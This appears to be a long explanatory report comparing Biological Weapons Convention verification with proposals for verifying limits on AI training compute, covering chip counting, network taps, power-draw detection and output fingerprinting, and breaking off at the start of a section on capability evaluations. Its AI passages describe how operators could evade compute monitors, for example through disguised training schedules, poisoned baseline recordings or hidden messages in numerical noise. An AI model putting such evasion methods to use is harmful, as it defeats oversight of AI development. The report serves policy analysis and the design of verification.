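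In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, and tried both consultations and a complaint to the Security Council. The consultations did not resolve the dispute, and only Russia and China voted for the investigation that Russia proposed to the Council. Western governments called the charge baseless, but they had no inspectors' report to cite because no standing body had the right to visit the laboratories.

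### Why counting fails

Material accountancy works for plutonium because none of it can appear in a store or a reprocessing plant unless someone brought it in, but microbes multiply. One that divides once an hour would have nearly 17 million descendants after a day, so a government could keep one vial in a freezer, destroy the rest of its stock in front of inspectors and start again. The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium, but bacteria have no equivalent figure because any living sample might be enough to regrow a stock.

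Laboratory staff can also sterilise a stock within hours if they hear that inspectors are coming, although some traces may survive. The tanks and freezers prove little, since vaccine makers use the same equipment. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, warn against watching only the highest-containment laboratories. A weapon could come from a less secure laboratory, or from a network of small ones.

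Much of the capability is skill, which inspectors cannot seal or weigh. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, causing 22 infections and five deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (2026). The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The suspect died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, he used knowledge and material from a lawful laboratory, so even a perfect search for secret laboratories would have missed him.

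Skill may also become less of a barrier. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a briefing for diplomats in August 2026 with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to the organisers' description, the most advanced AI systems are beginning to substitute for some of the hands-on knowledge and planning needed to misuse biology.

The convention bans everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. It has no list of forbidden items. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a CBW Events report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this the general purpose criterion and notes that it covers even undiscovered pathogens. But an inspector who found a fermentation tank would have to work out what it is for, which comes close to judging intention. Quantity is easier to check,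 because a stockpile can be far larger than any peaceful purpose could explain.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it on a larger scale than any other known violator. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat worked with military institutes on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s.

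Western governments had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent American scientists found the explanation plausible. As Hindustan Times recounts, investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. They could do this only after the Soviet Union collapsed and they could visit the city and interview families. An outbreak is hard to hide, but without access outsiders may be unable to tell whether it began naturally or with an accident at a weapons plant.

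Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the organisation actually did. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not have shown what was growing inside. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts visit four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw production capacity and test chambers that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive. Alibek, who had helped to prepare the sites, moved to the United States in 1992 and described how staff had cleaned up and rehearsed their explanations.

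That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time. Visits to military sites would follow once the three countries had settled the rules. Western teams visited several Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and a Russian team then toured sites in America and Britain, including commercial drug plants.

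The visits confirmed that supposedly civilian sites had been built to produce agents on a scale far beyond any medical need. The visits could not show that the work had ended everywhere, because the three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped after 1994. Russia's main military biological institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The US government has asserted in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

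Outsiders learned more at Stepnogorsk, a huge anthrax plant Alibek had once run. It stood in Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991 and had no reason to protect Soviet secrets. The Kazakh government let American experts in and later dismantled the plant with American help. As in South Africa and Syria after Assad, verification was much easier because the government wanted to be believed.

Defectors can reveal what inspectors cannot, including what a programme is for, but they can also lie. An Iraqi codenamed Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for war in February 2003, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Pasechnik's account was more trustworthy because Western experts could visit the places he described and Alibek later confirmed it independently.

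### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

After the 1991 war, Iraq told UNSCOM, the UN commission that could inspect anywhere in the country, that it had done only a little biological research for defence. It described Al Hakam, a remote plant with large fermentation tanks, as an animal feed factory. Inspectors thought the isolation and heavy security were odd for a feed factory, but the tanks could have been used to make either animal feed or biological weapons agents.

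UNSCOM's inspectors made progress by checking what a weapons programme would have consumed. Bacteria need a growth medium, a mixture of nutrients that hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. The inspectors used tips from intelligence services and records from foreign suppliers to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, mostly in 1988. They could account for about 22 tonnes. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years.

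Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed the missing medium at provincial hospitals in 1991. The inspectors pointed out that the suppliers had shipped it in large drums. Hospitals normally buy small packs, because the medium spoils once a pack is opened.

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the material to make biological agents for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced such agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, after Hussein Kamel's defection, it admitted that it had done so. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main production plant, the following year.

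This was material accounting of a sort, but the inspectors weighed an ingredient instead of the weapon. Growth medium does not multiply, so the sum made sense:

unexplained medium = imports − stocks found − plausible civilian use

It worked because Iraq had bought the medium abroad in a few large orders, and the sellers kept records that Iraqi officials could not alter. Inspectors could also visit the hospitals and warehouses that were supposed to have received it. Above all, the gap was so much larger than Iraq's civilian needs that the errors in all three figures hardly mattered.

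In a country with a large biotechnology industry, the same calculation would show very little. If its companies used 2,000 tonnes of medium a year and inspectors could estimate that use to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 20 tonnes, more than the total missing in Iraq. A country that made its own medium would have no import records to check, and a small programme might use too little to detect in any country.

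Even in Iraq, the method could show that someone had probably grown large amounts of bacteria, but not whether any were left. In January 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration had left out about 650 kg of imported growth medium. That was a little over three years of hospital use, not 85, so an innocent explanation was much more likely.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

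In 1991, members of the convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine whether compliance could be verified. The group studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Some could work from a distance, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, while others needed inspectors on site to take samples and interview staff. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted from forbidden work.

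They left some hard technical questions open. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994), further work would have to deal with the identity of agents and with types and quantities. The paper also records general support for a follow-up group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

Progress was slow. Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on, and in BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) even the opening sentence on declarations was in brackets. Further brackets within that sentence enclosed the 60-day deadline for a first declaration and the word "verification" in the protocol's name.

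By the spring of 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and highest-containment laboratories, among other things. A new organisation would have sent inspectors on short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites. A member could also have asked the organisation to investigate a suspicious outbreak or a particular site, declared or not.

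The United States rejected the text that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make the convention easier to verify and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. He also said inspections would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

The American argument about detection was strong when applied to random visits. A state could keep its weapons work away from the sites it declared, or explain it as vaccine research, as Soviet officials had done. The US government also had evidence from a test of its own. Around 1999 a Pentagon agency had a small team buy ordinary commercial equipment and build a working plant in the Nevada desert, where it grew harmless bacteria. The purchases reportedly attracted no attention.

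The New York Times revealed that project in September 2001. It also revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. American officials said that the work was defensive and legal. The report gave critics reason to suspect that the United States opposed inspections partly to avoid explaining its own awkward projects. But it also supported the official argument against inspections, because inspectors who could confirm that such work was defensive might also learn where American defences were weak.

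Supporters of the protocol, who included most European governments, replied that inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. A state with a secret programme would have to prepare a cover story for each visit, and any employee might give the programme away. If each year of visits had only a 5% chance of exposing a programme, the chance of exposing it would be 40% within ten years and 64% within 20, which is about how long the Soviet programme lasted. Honest states would also build a record of openness, which would make a sudden refusal more suspicious.

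That calculation assumes that each year gives inspectors a fresh chance of finding a programme. If the programme is in a building they never visit, the probability stays at zero. The visits to Soviet sites in 1991 were revealing because Pasechnik had told the visitors where to go, and random visits to declared sites would rarely have such information behind them. The investigations on request might have had it, but governments have never used a similar right under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States was therefore probably right that the protocol would seldom have caught a careful cheat. Its claim that the protocol would do so little to deter one was less convincing, since even a small risk of exposure makes a secret programme less attractive.

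In December 2001 the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists. When members set up a new group 21 years later, they explicitly stated that it did not replace the old one.

In the meantime, the convention's main source of information was annual reports called confidence-building measures, in which governments describe matters such as their biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 reports by December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row. Still, only about six in ten members submitted one, and nobody checks the contents. The Soviet Union took part from the start, while Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons.

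### A new working group

In December 2022, a review conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The United States called the outcome a step forward, in a statement carried by EIN Presswire, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Verification was one of the group's seven topics, which also included scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years, and any member could block a decision because each one required consensus.

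The members soon found it easier to agree to keep discussing verification than to agree on what it should be. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman circulated that October, would create a second working group to develop measures that could provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance", but it would not create any inspections. The measures might include compulsory declarations, on-site or remote checks, and investigations of alleged violations. The second group would also consider whether the convention needs its own organisation. It would normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

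CBW Events reported a clear consensus at the February 2026 session in favour of the second group, but the members disagreed on two questions about its task.

One question was whether the group should consider only legally binding measures. Some delegations maintained, as they had in 2022, that no voluntary verification system can be effective. Others thought that voluntary measures could reinforce a legally binding core. The chairman's text mentioned "possible" legally binding measures, which left the matter open. After consultations, the Dutch facilitator recommended returning to that wording, but in August the United States raised questions about even that.

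The other question was which promises to verify. The United States wanted the second group to focus on the bans themselves and on the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. Some wanted to include other prohibitions in the convention, such as the ban on helping another state to acquire biological weapons. Others wanted to verify every article, including Article X, under which members promise to share biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes.

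Article X has divided members for decades. Some importing countries want the right to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. Some governments therefore want to negotiate inspections and access to technology together. Even a technically excellent inspection plan could fail if it offered these governments too little access in return.

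### Indicators instead of inventories

The International Science Council's paper for the working group starts from the position that verification cannot give a yes or no answer in biology. Zakaria and Naik define verification as the process by which governments judge compliance. They want it to build confidence, deter cheating and detect violations when something suspicious happens.

Critics consider lists of dangerous pathogens inadequate, and even harmful if they create a false sense of security, because scientists can now modify organisms that seem harmless. A list could also quickly become outdated. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, Hindustan Times reports. Those viruses infect only bacteria and may be useful in medicine, but no earlier list could have named them.

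Instead of relying on lists, a designated body would search many kinds of data for warning signs, such as unusual outbreaks, strange purchases by laboratories, a sudden burden on hospitals and new military activity. It would compare these signs with governments' annual reports under the convention and their existing reports to the World Health Organization and the Security Council. The body would rank measures by cost and by how much they deter, and increase its checks on states with more advanced biological research. Certain agreed events would trigger an investigation, and a state could appeal against its assessment.

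Combining sources in this way should make lying harder, because a false report would have to match several others. But governments write most of those reports themselves, and most of the warning signs also have innocent causes. Suppose that five laboratories out of 10,000 were working on weapons, and that the system flagged 80% of these and only 2% of the others. It would flag four laboratories that were working on weapons and about 200 that were not. The flags could help in deciding where to look, but only if somebody had the right to visit the flagged laboratories and could tell which ones were working on weapons.

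The paper also proposes grading each state on a scale that runs from compliance, through "in process of building compliance", to deliberate non-compliance. This would separate a poor country with weak laboratory rules from one that is cheating, and direct technical help to the first. But the middle of the scale measures administration, so a rich state with strict laws, good laboratories and a secret programme could get an excellent grade until someone found the programme. Assigning the lowest grade would still require evidence that the convention has never had a reliable way to obtain.

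President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. In *The Invisible Inspectors*, Malone, a sympathetic American commentator, describes six kinds of monitoring that such a system might combine, including searches of genetic databases, orders for synthetic DNA and flows of money. He demonstrates the idea on the origins of the Covid-19 virus, starting from one laboratory in Wuhan that many people already suspected. This is a poor test because anyone who searches a suspect's records for suspicious patterns is likely to find some, and nobody knows how many innocent laboratories would look just as bad.

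The United States and Germany presented AI tools to delegates in August 2026. Their description of the event on UNODA's website distinguishes practical near-term uses from later ones that require more mature models and better data. Software might read reports and purchase records much faster than people can, but it cannot find records that a government never made or does not share.

### The last five days

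As of December 2025, delegates had agreed on about half of the working group's draft, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of the February session the share had risen to 75%, which includes text that delegates had accepted only in informal talks. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) puts it at 93.5% after the August session.

These percentages overstate the progress, because the group left the hardest passages until last and everything is provisional until members accept the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. He had already set aside two disputes, one about which future decisions would need consensus and the other about the powers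 of the annual meeting of members. Russia and Iran had raised objections throughout the recent sessions, and the United States opposed several passages that most others supported.

The group did make progress on verification on the last day. An automatic transcript published by the United Nations shows the Dutch facilitator presenting three short paragraphs on what the second group should discuss. They follow the structure of the convention's first article, covering prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, and nobody objected to them.

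The compromise keeps the discussion close to the bans, as the United States wanted, but leaves open whether other articles also need verification. Because it includes quantities, the experts also have a reason to return to the sort of question UNSCOM asked about growth medium. The facilitator said he had deliberately avoided telling the experts too much about what to discuss.

The working group's tenth and last planned session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*. Any report its members agree on will go to a review conference in 2027. Meyer has suggested looking for parts of the package that the conference could put into effect at once instead of waiting until 2032. Inspections are unlikely to be among them, because the second group would still have to design them and governments would then have to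 accept them.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Work under that treaty could improve investigations of alleged attacks, and it would avoid the quarrel over Article X, which has no equivalent in the protocol. But investigators would be looking for evidence that a biological weapon had been used, so they would not be checking whether a state had made one.

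## AI training: can computing power be accounted for like plutonium?

Inspectors could in principle count the chips that developers use to train AI models, because chips, unlike microbes, do not multiply. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. More computing power, or compute, has generally produced more capable models, so governments have used it as a rough measure of risk. From 2023 to 2025, an American executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some researchers want an international agreement to set a similar limit, which inspectors would enforce by tracking chips and the data centres that house them.

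### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The size of a training run is

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 29,000 such chips running for 100 days.

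That figure is the nearest thing AI has to the IAEA's significant quantity, but it is much less stable. A patient developer could use 9,600 chips for 300 days instead. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed fell threefold every year, the numbers would shrink quickly:

| Years from now | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power, at 1 kW per chip |
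|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 9,600 | 9.6 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |
| 4 | 360 | 0.36 MW |

Skill also reduces the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but even Cochran's lowest estimate is an eighth of the IAEA's figure. If compute requirements fell threefold each year, they would drop more than eightfold in two years. If an agreement kept its limit at 10^26, developers could soon build equally capable models without breaking it. If it lowered the limit to keep up, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

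### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. For declared computing, a verifier must confirm that a model and its outputs came from the work the developer reported, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. The verifier must also establish that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

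They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis need research |
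| Analogue sensors | Meters help estimate the total computing done, while secure computers repeat some of the declared work | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use already, but hard for other countries to check |

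Baker and colleagues think that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would escape one time in 64. But taps and sensors in declared data centres detect nothing in an undeclared one. If the chip features failed there too, only the three layers that rely on people would remain, and a cheat would escape one time in eight. The chance that those layers expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are.

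The framework covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would cover the 29,000-chip run but not the 360-chip one. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, though many of these solutions are still theoretical. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially.

### Inspectors with clipboards

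*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. One is a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. In this comparison, it shares most of its methods with the RAND paper, including on-site inspectors, cameras, and monitoring inside and outside the chips. The Oxford report also includes ways to prevent a forbidden run, such as slowing the connections between groups of chips, requiring approval before training, and making chips need a licence to operate. The RAND paper concentrates on detecting violations, partly by repeating declared work to check that it gives the declared result.

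The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies risks from advanced AI, has described a simpler first step. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. This needs no new technology and could begin as soon as governments agreed to it. Scher and Thiergart also argue that closer access can often make up for missing technology.

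A count shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. To verify how chips are used, Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between them. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run, so the groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code. But a developer allowed to train large models would need some data centres without such restrictions, and inspectors would need another way to check those.

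In June 2026 MIRI published a more technical plan for quickly fitting verification equipment to existing data centres, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026). The equipment would record network traffic, and some of the computation would then be repeated to confirm that it was what the operator had declared. Each side would supply computers it trusts and the results would be compared, which avoids having to build one machine that both sides trust. But the paper is a design, published partly to find out whether other researchers agree with it.

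### Balancing a data centre's books

Researchers call the AI version of material accountancy "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and the verifier checks a sample of the entries. What remains is similar to material unaccounted for:

unexplained operations = operations the chips could have done − declared operations

If too few operations remain for a forbidden run, the operator passes. As at Rokkasho, a small error in a very large total can exceed the amount that matters. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above, running at full speed for a year, could do about 3.2 × 10^27 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is about 3% of that.

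Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, which limits how well a power meter outside the chips can measure total computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this with measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips. The energy an operation needs depends on the voltage, the number format, where the data is stored and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the saved energy for secret work.

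In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the data centre's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format in which the chip is faster. The 116% figure is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but the researchers also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. For the data centre with 100,000 chips, 5.9% would leave room for nearly two forbidden runs a year, and 41% for about 13. These calculations assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

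Even an honest operator may not be able to reproduce its own output exactly when it repeats a computation, because chips do many low-precision calculations at once and small differences in how they combine them can change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a dishonest operator could blame this noise for discrepancies, or hide messages in it. The paper seeks to make inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers, exactly repeatable, and notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has described software with the same purpose.

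### Recognising training from outside

A verifier may not need to count every operation if it can tell what kind of work the chips are doing. In a data centre declared for inference, any training would be suspicious.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of data. Two earlier studies from 2026 had taught software to recognise training, with 97% and 98% accuracy. The detection rate fell to less than half for some disguises the software had not seen before, though a second test in one of the studies largely solved the problem. Kimpson instead gave his software examples only of the declared work, inference and idling, and had it flag anything else. An operator could hide training from this software only by making the training look like the declared work.

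He then alternated inference with short bursts of training. The software detected all 188 of the bursts he scored, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Other disguises, such as running training and inference side by side, also failed. But the model he trained was tiny by industry standards, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this software.

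A single false alarm is too little evidence to estimate a reliable rate. But if the observed rate held for every chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which is reasonable because a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step.

Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the recordings of permitted work, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. The operator can secretly run training at the same time. When he added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the software completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It still raised no alarms on declared work and detected ordinary training, so a routine test would not have exposed the problem. The IAEA has a similar problem when a state leaves plutonium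 out of its first report.

Inspectors may not get close enough to attach a probe to every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a single meter on a building's power supply could be used to detect training. About once a second during a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the software detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

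In small experiments, the developer also needed 93 to 267% more compute to train an equally good model with that disguise. If the same were true of large runs, one that normally takes 29,000 chips would take between 56,000 and 106,000. But the researchers simulated the power use rather than measuring it in a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm of power use would also set off the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) had warned that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false alarm rates. The simulations provide some of these rates, but only for the kinds of work they included.

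Another approach is to monitor what leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every link to the outside world and record a short digital fingerprint of everything that passed. The operator would keep the original data, and the verifier could later pick records at random to be checked at a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one in every thousand, but only about a 0.3% chance if one in a million were false.

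The device would make it hard to send out a secretly trained model, but it would not stop the training itself. It relies on guards and cameras to ensure that there are no other connections and that nobody carries the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### The chips nobody can place

This equipment is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It searched public sources for large sites, so governments could certainly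 find more.

Inspectors would need to find nearly all of the chips. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, enough for seven training runs of the present size. If the number of chips needed per run fell to a third each year, the same error would be enough for 63 runs after two years.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A 29 MW site is well above that threshold. After one year of falling computing requirements, a developer could do an equivalent run at 9.6 MW. A developer could also do this today by letting the run take 300 days. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as computing requirements drop. They expect checks on known data centres and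 newly made chips to remain much more effective.

If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any they missed would slowly become outdated or break down, but those still working would become more useful as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model fell.

### Chips as centrifuges

Chips are more like centrifuges than like plutonium or enriched uranium, with which advocates of compute limits often compare them. Both chips and centrifuges are machines that make the dangerous product, which for chips is the trained model. Chips are easier to track than centrifuges or nuclear material in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands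 makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

Chips also come as separate items with serial numbers, so a careful count can be exact, unlike a measurement of plutonium in pipes and tanks. And they use a lot of power. Even if the requirements for a training run fell threefold each year for four years, it would still need more than three times the 100 kW that Miller allowed for a small centrifuge plant.

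But an exact count of chips shows only what an operator could do. A training run leaves only records and the model, so inspectors who suspect that a data centre was used for forbidden work last year have no equivalent of swabbing for uranium dust.

Critics also point to ways around a limit that have no exact nuclear equivalent.

A state could smuggle chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, if that failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them. They consider only whether this is technically possible, and few governments would want to stop the supply of chips to the whole world. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could be roughly located by how quickly they answer signals from servers in known places. A chip that replied within five milliseconds could be no more than 750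 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

A foreign developer could also rent chips in a declared data centre, so the wrong person could be using them even if every chip was in place. Some proposals would require computing companies to check customers' identities, while taps and sensors would monitor the work regardless of who paid for it. The United States already treats rental as a gap in its export controls. On 16 November 2026 it tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

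Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, which would let several small data centres do the work of a large one. A run of 3,200 chips could be spread over 32 buildings that each used about 100 kW. This is a major reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for data centres. Requiring slow connections would help at monitored sites, but inspectors could not enforce this at sites they had not found.

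Limits on training may also miss part of what makes a model capable. Some models do better when they use more compute on each answer, and developers can improve a model after its main training run. Much of that later work involves generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually also have to cover inference and later training. That would require knowing about every copy of a model and monitoring its use, which they call difficult.

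The hardest objection to answer is that anyone can copy a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Counting chips cannot recover a leaked copy. Advocates of chip accounting reply that strong security could keep the weights inside a monitored data centre, and that serving a large model to millions of people still takes many chips. But security cannot protect models that their owners have already released or lost, and the need for chips would hamper mass deployment more than a small group that needed only a few copies.

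Chip counts still have some use despite these objections. For the next year or two, a very large training run would probably be hard to hide from inspectors who could visit data centres and factories. This is much less certain for a determined state that already has undeclared chips and can wait a few years. Baker and colleagues also stress that a limit on operations is only a proxy for danger. Even perfect accounts would not show whether a model below the limit was dangerous.

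### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States would be the most important parties to an agreement on training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump showed little interest in going further, telling reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

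Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, widened the agenda slightly in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies could share such practices without giving foreign inspectors access to their models.

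Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's account was more general, saying that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chip inspectors could not monitor it, because the same computer can recommend a strike or order one.

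On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would require or when they would apply. Neither government has announced a limit on training, a shared count of chips or visits to each other's data centres. At the same press conference Trump repeated that China makes chips too. Bessent thinks the Chinese industry is many years behind, but nobody could track every new chip unless Chinese factories let inspectors in.

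## AI models: can testing show that a capability is missing?

Counting chips can show at most how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. Testers usually find that out through a capability evaluation, in which they give the model a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, and see whether it succeeds. If the model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that they did not get it to succeed. Success therefore sets a lower bound on the model's abilities, while a government concerned about the danger wants an upper bound.

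Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers reword their instructions, give the model software tools and let it work for longer. If they do this badly, their tests have a low probability of detecting a capability the model has.

### What thirty failures prove

Suppose that a model tries a task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives

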